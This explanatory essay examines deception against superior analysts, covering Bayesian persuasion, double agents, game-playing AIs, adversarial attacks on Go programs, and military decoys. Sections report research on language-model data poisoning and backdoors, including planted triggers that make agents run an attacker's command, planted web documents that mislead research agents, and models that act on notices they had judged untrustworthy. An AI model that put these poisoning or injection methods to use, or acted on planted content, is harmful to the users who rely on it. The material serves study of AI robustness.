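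Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can decide how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but he must report the results honestly.

The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it will point to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She has no better option, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that half the people she convicts are innocent.

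The judge gets 70 cases in 100 right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. The prosecutor has taken all the benefit of the investigation. A more intelligent judge would do no better, because this one is already reasoning perfectly. The judge could do better by ordering her own tests. If she required a 90 per cent chance of guilt, the prosecutor could get only 33 convictions, but she would sometimes acquit people who were more likely guilty than not.

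A government could use the same method when it negotiates with weapons inspectors. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it has no secret programme, and its rivals will lift sanctions if they become at least 50 per cent sure of this. The government proposes inspections that always clear an innocent country and clear a guilty one three times in seven. Its rivals will then lift sanctions 60 per cent of the time. An innocent government would always pass, so it has no reason to object, and proposing the inspections does not reveal guilt.

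The method works only if the prosecutor has to report the result honestly. If he could change any result he disliked, the judge would ignore his reports and go back to acquitting everyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the cases in between, where the sender can sometimes replace an official report with a message of its choice. Suppose the prosecutor can secretly do this in one case out of five. He can still get 60 convictions by making the official investigation more accurate, so that it wrongly points to guilt for only two in seven innocent defendants. His secret changes bring the share of innocent defendants reported guilty back up to three in seven. But if he can change more than three results in seven, the judge stops convicting anyone, even if the official investigation is perfect.

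A target should want to know whether the other side can alter a report after seeing the result. Sealed cameras and independent laboratories make such changes harder, but they also make tests that a deceiver designed in its own favour more persuasive.

The deceiver also has to know the target's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. The share of defendants who are guilty could be as low as 20 per cent, if each convicted defendant had a 50 per cent chance of being guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent. It could be as high as almost 70 per cent, if everyone convicted was guilty and each acquitted defendant had almost a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. An investigation designed for a prior of 30 per cent fails completely if the true figure is 20 per cent, because a report of guilt would be right only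 37 per cent of the time and the judge would ignore it. A superior analyst that keeps its prior secret can force the deceiver to choose a more informative test to be safe.

### Saving a deceptive asset

A double agent may tell the truth for years because a lie would end his usefulness. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) studied when to use such an asset. He applied the same reasoning to broken codes, new weapons and sudden changes in routine, all of which the enemy may discover once they are used.

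Suppose a service has a series of occasions to deceive the enemy through its double agent. The stakes are 1 on 90 per cent of occasions and 20 on the other 10 per cent. Using the agent wins the stakes but exposes him. Holding him back loses the stakes, because the enemy benefits from the true information he supplies. Each time the service waits, there is also a 2 per cent chance that the enemy has found him out for some other reason.

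If the service uses the agent at the first opportunity, it gains 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 on average. If it waits for stakes of 20, the agent's value *V* satisfies

*V* = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.98*V*)

so *V* is about 9.3. Waiting is more than three times as valuable, even though the service has to give away true information nine times on average before it gets a big opportunity. The chance of exposure after each wait would have to reach about 31 per cent before using the agent immediately became the better policy.

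Holding out for the perfect occasion can be a mistake, though. Axelrod illustrates this with a die. If using the asset wins twice the number rolled, in dollars, and waiting loses that number, the player does best by waiting for a three or higher, which earns $8.25 on average. Taking the first roll earns an average of $7, and holding out for a six loses an average of $3 because the losses from earlier rolls outweigh the larger prize.

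Suppose an enemy makes the sources it controls tell the truth when little is at stake and lie when a lot is. An analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy controls a particular source, which then sends fifty accurate reports on minor matters. A controlled source would have sent accurate reports too, so if an honest source never makes mistakes, the chance of control is still 20 per cent, and so is the chance that the next important report is a lie. An analyst who judged by the record alone might put the chance of a lie at about 2 per cent.

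A perfect record could count against a source, just as perfect agreement between sources can. If honest sources are right 98 per cent of the time, they get fifty reports in a row right only about 36 per cent of the time. If controlled sources never slip, such a run raises the chance that the source is controlled from 20 to 41 per cent. A careful deceiver would avoid this by adding a few honest-looking errors.

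Crawford describes a related 1985 model by Sobel in which a receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do too until an opportunity is important enough to sacrifice their reputation for. Axelrod concluded that leaders tend to be most overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large, because they have learned how their opponents behave from occasions when too little was at stake to justify deception.

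A superior analyst would avoid the arithmetical mistake by keeping separate records for minor and major reports. It would still have little more evidence, since major occasions are rare and a controlled source may lie on only one of them. As with Nosenko, it could learn more from how much the source's true reports had harmed the enemy. Giving away fifty trivial facts would do the enemy very little harm. If the reports led to the sinking of enemy ships, the enemy would accept that loss only if it expected a very large gain in return, and the analyst could ask whether any such gain was possible.

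Axelrod also suggested that better observation may increase the potential for surprise and deception. For example, a target with better cameras can learn its enemy's routines in more detail and come to rely on them. The enemy can then exploit that reliance by changing a routine once, on the day that matters, or by keeping to one, as Egypt did with its annual exercises.

The target can sometimes make deception less valuable by changing the stakes. Axelrod points out that countries can divide a treaty into stages so that neither side has a single large prize to gain by cheating. Many troop withdrawals work this way. In the double-agent example, if every occasion had stakes of 1, the agent would be worth only 1 to the service instead of 9.3, and there would be no reason to save him for a later one. A government can divide some decisions into stages, such as lifting sanctions, but it can't easily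 do so when it must judge whether an invasion will come tomorrow.

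## How do AI systems cope with hidden and falsified information?

AI systems now beat the best human players at games in which each side hides most of its forces. They cope much worse with planted false information, even when the truth is available to them.

### Hidden pieces in Stratego

In the board game Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces of different ranks in secret. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece's square, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one usually comes off the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag. Players often bluff, for example by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong in the hope that the opponent will retreat.

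*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans. In Stratego, the opponent's pieces could be in any of more than 10³³ arrangements, whereas Texas hold'em poker has only 1,326 possible hands. The most successful earlier methods for games with hidden information required too much computation as the number of possibilities grew.

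Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself, without human examples. One neural network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, and both shifted towards choices that tended to win. The researchers kept some randomness in these choices, because an opponent can easily read a player who always does the same thing. When they reduced the randomness too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then stopped learning, and often became easy to exploit.

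They then trained another network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. In self-play, the computer had a record of both sides' pieces, so it could check every estimate.

In a real game, Ataraxos uses these estimates to sample complete boards, choosing more likely arrangements more often. It plays out each possible move on the sampled boards, up to 40 turns ahead, and averages the results. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance that an advancing piece is strong and a 40 per cent chance that it is a bluff. If attacking wins the game 20 per cent of the time against a strong piece and 70 per cent of the time against a bluff, it wins 40 per cent of the time on average. If retreating wins 45 per cent of the time, Ataraxos will favour retreating. It picks its move at random, giving better moves a higher probability, so the opponent cannot be sure what it will do.

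Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, and he earned extra money for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. A version for Barrage, a shorter variant with eight pieces a side and more bluffing, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players.

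Ataraxos did all this without studying its opponents or learning Niemeijer's habits. It estimates which pieces a player like itself would have. It relies on being hard to exploit, like the defender who tosses a coin to decide which site to guard. This reduces what an opponent can gain by bluffing, but it doesn't identify bluffs.

### Fog of war in Generals.io

Generals.io is an online game in which each player has a hidden base and a growing army on a large grid. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them. They can feint towards one flank and attack on the other, or send an army through unseen squares to strike the enemy's base from behind.

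*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a Generals.io program trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. Over two months on the game's public ranking, it won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 games.

The researchers found a part of the network that seemed to track the enemy's base. They divided the board into 64 blocks and checked whether the block this part weighted most heavily was the one with the base. After the two sides had met, but before the program had seen the base, it was the right block 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. In one game, the program narrowed its search even though it had seen nothing new of the enemy. One possible explanation is that an enemy based nearby would already have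 attacked. Heuer advised analysts to draw this kind of conclusion from missing evidence, and the network may have learned to do so from wins and losses alone. However, the researchers did not show that this part of the network influences the program's moves.

### What the games leave out

Stratego and Generals.io both involve denial and misleading moves, but neither has a controlled channel, so whatever a program sees on the board is really there. A Stratego player can bluff with the 40 real pieces but can't add another, whereas in 1944 the British added fictitious divisions to the German picture of the forces in England. Generals.io limits deception further by showing both players the true size of each army. With similar information, the Germans could not have overestimated the number of Allied divisions by half.

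The programs also had exact rules and almost unlimited practice. After every practice game, they could compare their estimates with the truth. Counterintelligence officers rarely get such feedback, as the long dispute over Nosenko showed. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which somebody can build a fast, accurate simulator, which nobody could have done for Sadat's decision to go to war in 1973.

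These results are therefore good evidence that machines can reason well about what an opponent is hiding, but weak evidence about whether they can detect false reports.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Both players in Go can see every stone, and the best programs have long been far stronger than any human. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The opponents won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

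Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, adding positions from the known attacks to its training. KataGo then defended well against the original opponent, but a newly trained opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched about a thousand times as much before each move as it needs to for superhuman play.

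The researchers next put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. By the end it could beat almost every opponent from the earlier rounds. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81 per cent of its games at a moderate search setting. As a last defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but the resulting program had the same weakness.

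Searching more before each move generally made KataGo harder to beat, but not safe from attack. Most of the successful attacks exploited the same mistake in slightly different forms. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid it, but the programs kept failing to generalise from one form to the next.

KataGo had all the information it needed, so a better mind would have avoided this error. A mind can therefore be far better than any human on average and still make such errors. The attackers had a big advantage over most deceivers because they could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked while they trained. Niemeijer had only twenty games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, so his failure to find one is not strong evidence that none exists.

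A government that wanted to deceive a superhuman analyst would benefit from having a copy of it to practise on. It could test thousands of lies in private and use only one that fooled the copy. The British had a less useful check in 1944, when they learned from decrypts how Berlin had reacted to each lie, but only after they had told it.

### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Some of the text may therefore come from people trying to change how a model behaves, a tactic called data poisoning. Researchers often study backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

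Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They planted the same numbers of poisoned documents for each size, although the larger models generally learned from more text. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger phrase when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did when trained on 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

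This seems to conflict with Huber's result that the harm a deceiver can do to an average depends on the share of the data it controls. The likely explanation is that honest estimates of an army's size contradict the false ones, but honest documents never mention the trigger phrase, so adding more of them provides no evidence about what should follow it. If so, a false claim about an obscure factory would be easier to plant than one about a famous event, because fewer honest documents would contradict it. The experiment did not test this.

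The share of poisoned text does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without aiming at any particular behaviour. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. The proportional increase in perplexity on clean text followed an approximate power law:

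increase ≈ *C* × (share of text corrupted)ᵃ

The values of *C* and *a* depended on the model and how long it had trained, and both rose with model size in the experiments.

Larger models can also be easier to backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each test request containing the trigger, and counted the requests on which it produced the attacker's command at least once.

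| Model size (parameters) | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

Counting an attack as successful if even one of 32 attempts works favours the attacker, and a different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests even with the largest model. But success rose with model size for both triggers, apparently because larger models were better at learning the planted rule and retaining it through the clean training. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

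The number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share when developers fine-tune a finished model (train it further on a smaller set of examples). In 161 runs with one 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Adding more clean examples did not protect the model.

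Clean training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one that made a model switch from English to German, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted persisted through several stages of clean training.

None of these experiments tried to give a model a false belief about the world, such as the location of an army. The models were also much smaller than today's leading systems, so the trend might change at larger sizes. But a poisoned model has a problem that a human analyst with a suspicious report does not, because the analyst can set the report aside and reason without it. The model has no list of the documents that shaped each of its habits, and it may have to use those same habits to look for the poisoning.

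### Planted documents

Many AI systems search the web before they answer a question, so somebody can mislead their users by publishing something for the system to find, without tampering with the model. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) simulated this without changing the real web. When a search returned a page with a short planted text, 38 to 51 per cent of the resulting reports mentioned the planted material. A report can mention the material without accepting it, but other experiments have measured whether models adopt the false answer.

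In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not answer from memory. They asked six OpenAI models 587 questions, ten times each. In half the trials, one plausible false article appeared at the top of the first search results. The models could run unlimited searches, and several accurate articles supported the correct answer.

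*DRNOISE* (2026) used 100 tasks that required a model to combine records. One task was to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No honest document named the supplier, but two separate sets of records each led to the answer. The researchers then kept all the honest records and added a short trade review that named the wrong supplier.

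| Test | Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| *DRNOISE* | Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 44% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 19% |
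| *DRNOISE* | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 27% |

(Shah and Ozgur's two smallest models failed almost entirely with or without the false article. Qwen3-32B solved too few tasks for its last figure to mean much.)

People who used the same search tool as Shah and Ozgur's models scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it. The sample was small and came from only one of the worlds, but the scores show that the questions were answerable. The models failed partly because they did not look further. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 searches and page readings without the false article and 6.6 with it. The models remained very confident when they were wrong.

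In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 actually searched less when the false document was present, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1. It found at least one honest record in every task, but it collected a complete set in only 16 tasks, down from 45. An agent can fail in this way even if it reasons perfectly about everything it reads. Suppose it needs *m* more searches to disprove a false answer, and before each one there is a probability *s* that it will stop and accept what it has. It then gives the false answer with this probability:

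1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

If an AI system needs five searches and has a one in five chance of stopping before each, it will be wrong 67 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.4 failed mostly because it stopped searching too early. When given all the relevant records at once, together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. When it had to search for the records itself, a general instruction to verify its evidence raised its score only from 12 to 28. Instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67, but whoever wrote them knew what form the deception would take, which real analysts rarely know.

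### Recognising a falsehood and acting on it

Models can also accept a claim that they are able to recognise as false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, created 5,933 misleading documents for 100 research tasks, keeping a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading. They then gave such documents to research agents that ran on three of the five models. No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7 per cent did with one.

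Adding more documents made little difference. The share was 61.0 per cent with three and 58.3 per cent with five. Timing mattered much more. When the document was available from the start, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5 per cent when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that reads a claim early may still find something that contradicts it.

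The documents' apparent source mattered too. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54 per cent of reports when they seemed to come from highly respected institutions, and in 8 per cent when the institutions had little authority. Judging a document by its apparent source is sensible when the source is genuine, but a competent forger will choose a respected name. The Alam Halfa map posed a similar problem, because it looked just like the real maps British soldiers carried.

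Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested whether models act on information they judge untrustworthy. They gave five models 196 false notices and asked the models both to judge the notices and to act on them. The models took the harmful action in 27 to 99 per cent of the cases they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. This may partly reflect obedience, since the request to act came from the user. An oracle takes no actions, so it could not make this mistake, but its answer could still repeat a claim that it would have rejected if asked about it directly.

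A simple warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but the measures that reduced these actions could also stop models from completing legitimate tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences, a verification prompt at the start and a second agent that checked the finished report. With both, agents using one of the two research frameworks still adopted the false conclusion in 15 to 62 per cent of reports, depending on the model, compared with 60 to 76 per cent without them. For one model, the two defences together worked slightly worse than either alone, possibly because the checking agent searched the same sources and found the planted document again.

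Military analysts may face similar problems with systems that combine images, radar signals and intercepted messages. In *Operations in Deception* (2020), an essay for the Australian defence website The Forge, Jacob Simpson argued that such systems would be least reliable at the start of a war. Nobody has real data on a future war, so developers have to train the systems partly on simulations that reflect their own beliefs about the enemy. If the enemy behaved differently, the system could make mistakes until it adjusted. Simpson offered no test results, and he wrote when AI was far less capable. But his argument also applies to much better systems, because they too would begin the war with only their designers' simulations and whatever they had learned from past wars.

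### Has resistance risen with capability?

AI systems have clearly become better at games with hidden information. Earlier programs lost to the best Stratego players, but a newer one, Ataraxos, beats them. The improvement came from better methods rather than more computing power, since Ataraxos cost about one five-hundredth as much to train as a well-known earlier program that did not reach that level. The same methods also worked in several other games.

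There is no sign of a similar improvement for blind spots or poisoned training data. New opponents kept beating KataGo even though it was superhuman throughout. Among the small language models that researchers have poisoned, the larger ones were at least as vulnerable as the smaller ones. The result could be different for much more capable systems, but neither finding gives a reason to expect that.

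The evidence on planted documents is harder to interpret, partly because a better model has more correct answers that false material can turn wrong. *PHRBench* (2026) gave models false material of the kind that AI systems invent by mistake, and found that it harmed stronger models more. Without this material, the largest version of the Qwen2.5 model was 27.6 points more accurate than the smallest. Adding it lowered the largest version's accuracy by 8 points, twice the smallest version's loss. The largest version was still about 24 points more accurate with the false material, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers.

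The same choice of measure affects the results in *Synthetic Web*. GPT-5 lost more points than any other model, but it also gave the most correct answers when the false article was present. It kept a larger share of its accuracy than GPT-4o or o1, but a smaller share than o3. This is weak evidence of improvement between 2024 and 2025. Zhu and colleagues found no steady pattern among their three models. From the least to the most capable model, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 76, 60 and 65 per cent of reports in one research framework, and in 55, 50 and 60 per cent in the other.

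Some abilities that make a model more useful can also make it easier to mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The larger models were better at learning a rule from examples in a prompt, but also generally more likely to follow a rule that conflicted with reality. A leading model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the realistic answer only 14 per cent of the time. The ideal reasoner makes a similar mistake when it becomes 95 per cent confident in a deceiver's story because it assumes the evidence is genuine. Learning more from evidence helps only if the model also has a sound basis for deciding which evidence to trust.

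Developers have since released much stronger models than those tested, and the newer models may do considerably better. Most of the failures involving planted documents look like ones a more capable model could learn to avoid, because the honest records were there to find and GPT-5.4 could usually interpret them once it had them. But even a perfect score would not show how a model would cope with a deceiver who controls every channel and leaves too little honest evidence to answer the question, since the researchers always left enough.

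## What can deception protect against a superhuman adviser, and at what price?

AI will partly determine how many channels a deceiver can control, because it can both search for hidden forces and help hide them. Strategists disagree about whether it will help "finders" or "hiders" more.

### Will there be anywhere left to hide?

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 with few losses, senior American officers began to predict that they would soon see almost everything on a battlefield. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, expected that within a few decades his forces could find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth".

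*Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025), a review of the 2023 book of the same name, collects more recent versions of the prediction, which rely on AI and mostly concern nuclear weapons. A country can deter a nuclear attack if some of its own missiles would survive to strike back, and submarines and lorry-mounted launchers survive because the enemy can't find them. Rose Gottemoeller, an analyst Lin quotes, fears that sensors everywhere, combined with big data analysis, could make even these forces vulnerable. Others think AI could learn the routines crews follow when dispersing their launchers, and so work out where to look.

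Ukraine's defence AI chief similarly expects the advantage in war generally to go to the side whose system has more data and interprets it better (Hunder 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, also expects AI to make forces harder to hide, but concludes that camouflage and decoys will therefore become more valuable.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?*, argued that AI could help hiders at least as much as finders. They pointed out that armies had always planned even their successful deceptions haphazardly, and that software could plan them systematically. They had in mind a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes, the other tries to spot them, and each learns from the other's results. An army could use such a pair to create false radar or radio signatures of a missile battery.

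The enemy's software can learn to spot these fakes only if it has real examples to compare them with. Geist and Blumenthal therefore expected armies to add artificial-looking flaws to their real radio traffic. An enemy that took these flaws as signs of a fake would discard real signals.

They called an automated deception planner a "fog of war machine", and Edward Geist developed the idea in the book that Lin reviewed. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that Geist co-wrote, recommends that the American military use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won*, a fog of war machine would direct swarms of decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, and generate false radio traffic. It would also reveal some real forces when this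 added to the confusion. The US Army has begun to move in this direction, with deception becoming a primary task for its uncrewed vehicles, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026).

Better analysis makes hiding more expensive, but the hider can compensate by building more decoys for as long as they are cheap. Suppose an army mixes 20 real launchers with 180 decoys. An enemy that can't tell them apart has to attack all 200 targets to be sure of destroying the launchers. A better analyst who recognises nine decoys in ten, and never mistakes a launcher for a decoy, cuts the list to 38. To get it back up to 200, the army would have to build another 1,620 decoys.

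### Why more data may not be enough

Geist argues that no computer can be relied on to lift the fog of war, partly because the data may be false. To use doubtful data, an analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore. That theory must come from somewhere other than the reports, and any further data that might support it could also be false. Geist and Blumenthal concluded that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI.

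This is true, but a superior analyst need not commit to one set of assumptions. In 1973 it could have considered both the Israeli "Concept" and the possibility of a limited Egyptian attack, and changed the weight it gave each as reports came in. Some facts are also much harder to fake than others, so the analyst need not doubt everything equally. A wrong assumption does lasting harm only when the analyst never thinks of the right one, or when the evidence it receives would look the same under both.

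Geist's other reason is that more sensors rule out more false pictures of the battlefield but make the true one harder to compute. Suppose two radars each detect ten vehicles at slightly different positions, and the analyst has to decide which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, and a third radar raises the number of possible matchings to about 13 trillion. For two radars, a fast method finds the best pairing without trying every one. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody has found a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

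Lin thinks highly of the book but adds two qualifications. The mathematical result applies to the worst possible battlefield, and most real ones may be much easier. An approximate answer may also need far less computing than a perfect one. A deceiver would try to create the hardest cases, but it would have to use real lorries and transmitters, which limits how hard it can make them.

Whether an approximate answer is good enough depends on what the owner wants to do with it. Finding 19 of an enemy's 20 launchers would be very good in a conventional war, but in a nuclear war the twentieth could destroy a city. If the adviser has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher, its chance of finding all 20 is only 36 per cent. At 99 per cent for each launcher, it is 82 per cent, which leaves nearly a one in five chance of retaliation. The chances may not be independent, though, because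 an adviser that broke the code used to send the launchers their orders could find them all at once.

### Do hiders have a lasting advantage?

Geist and Blumenthal's argument rests largely on the claim that hiders know their own forces. An army can model itself in detail from its own records, while its enemy has to work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Lin adds that a country can simulate attacks on its own submarines and test countermeasures against them, but the attacker cannot test its plan against countermeasures it doesn't know about.

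However, a hider who knows what he has may not know how it looks to someone else. The Soviet planners of 1962 knew everything about their missiles and still thought palm trees would hide them. A simulated attack is useful only if the simulated enemy is as good as the real one. A superhuman analyst might notice a regularity that the hider's tests never covered, such as the way a loaded launcher wears down a road, and the hider would wrongly believe that the deception was working.

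Armies also know less about themselves than the argument assumes. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes a night in January 2025 at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk. The staff did not know whether their own side still held a trench that their men were due to occupy the next day. They knew that the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. The Ukrainians learned from this response to the false call that the Russians held the trench.

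The advantage can also wear off. Russia sends cheap foam and wooden drones towards Ukraine alongside armed ones, and fits these decoys with a lens that makes them look like the armed drones on radar. About half of the drones are decoys, according to press reports. Maurin expects a decoy to work best when it is new, because software trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so this admission goes against a commercial interest, but Maurin presents the effect of decoys on automated systems as a hypothesis rather than a result.

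People hiding physical objects, then, seem to start with an advantage, but they must keep renewing it. The advantage lasts longer when they are hiding decisions, such as Sadat's in 1973.

A commander can deceive an enemy who sees his whole army by hiding what he plans to do with it. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, give the example of Cannae, where Hannibal of Carthage faced a much larger Roman army in 216 BC. The Romans could see virtually all of Hannibal's troops, including the weak ones in the centre. They attacked the centre, as Hannibal had expected, and his stronger troops closed in from both sides and destroyed them. But Cannae is weak evidence that such a deception would defeat a superior analyst, because the Romans had enough information to suspect a trap. Hannibal had already ambushed one Roman army, and his stronger troops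 were standing in plain view on either side.

Askew and Salinas also suggest trying to break an enemy's trust in its AI. This could work against a superhuman adviser because people decide whether to follow its advice. A deceiver who controlled one minor channel could get the adviser to repeat a falsehood about something unimportant, then publicly expose the mistake. Even if the adviser had attached a suitable warning to its answer, a general who remembered only the mistake might ignore its next answer about something important.

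### Questions a rival cannot falsify

An oracle's owner may have many questions unrelated to a rival's secrets. How a rival can interfere with the oracle's answer to any question depends on where the evidence comes from.

| Question | What would settle it | What a rival can do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical statement true? | A proof that the owner can check | Nothing |
| Will this alloy survive at 1,000 °C? | A test in the owner's laboratory | Sabotage the laboratory |
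| How many missiles does the rival have? | Observations of the rival | Hide missiles and build decoys |
| Would the rival's generals obey an order to attack? | Reports about them and their past behaviour | Plant reports and stage displays of loyalty |
| Will the rival attack next year? | A decision that it may not have made yet | Hide the decision or change it |

A rival can interfere with an experiment only by getting into the laboratory. The Stuxnet computer program got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010 and damaged centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. An owner who repeats an experiment with different instruments in a different building will usually notice such interference. A rival could also publish false results, which would waste the owner's time until somebody tried to reproduce them.

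Deception therefore limits what an oracle can tell its owner about an opponent much more than it limits technological progress. But it can still misdirect research. If a rival convinces the owner that it has a new kind of submarine, the owner may ask how to detect it, and the oracle may give a perfect answer even though the submarine doesn't exist.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a similar distinction for a different reason. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. They expect a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy, because nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. They also think the world is so chaotic that, beyond some point in the future, even a very able forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.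 This limit would apply even if nobody lied, but a rival can use deception to make the near future hard to predict as well.

Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They note that the heads of large Swedish companies had scored lower on the army's cognitive tests than doctors but earned about three times as much. This suggests that leaders need qualities besides intelligence, but differences among people are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. They also wrote when GPT-3 was a prominent language model, and their remark that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had achieved little outside games is out of date.

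*6 Potential Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* rejects as "too clean" the view that a firm with sole access to a language model capable of "strategic thinking" would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could stop it. That view relies mainly on the idea that the model would improve itself. A rival's lies could do little to prevent this, because the owner can test whether a new model is better than the old one.

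Barak and Edelman discuss six "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought an AI system might develop. Deception is a serious obstacle to two of them, strategising and social manipulation, because both require accurate beliefs about other people. It could hinder hacking a little, since a target can set up decoy computers for intruders to attack. It does almost nothing against the other three, which are technology research, economic productivity and the improvement of AI systems. If an oracle gave its owner a decisive advantage, that advantage would more likely come from these three than from seeing through the plans of foreign governments.

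Technology could also remove deception's protection. An oracle that can't tell whether a patch of sea contains a submarine might design a sensor that can detect one, and a rival can't change the physics the sensor relies on. Mathematics might break the rival's codes, as it helped the British do in the Second World War. A rival could therefore keep its plans secret for a year and still fall hopelessly behind within ten. But an oracle only answers questions, so its owner would have to build the sensors, and the rival would use that time to prepare countermeasures.

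### Asking the oracle to deceive

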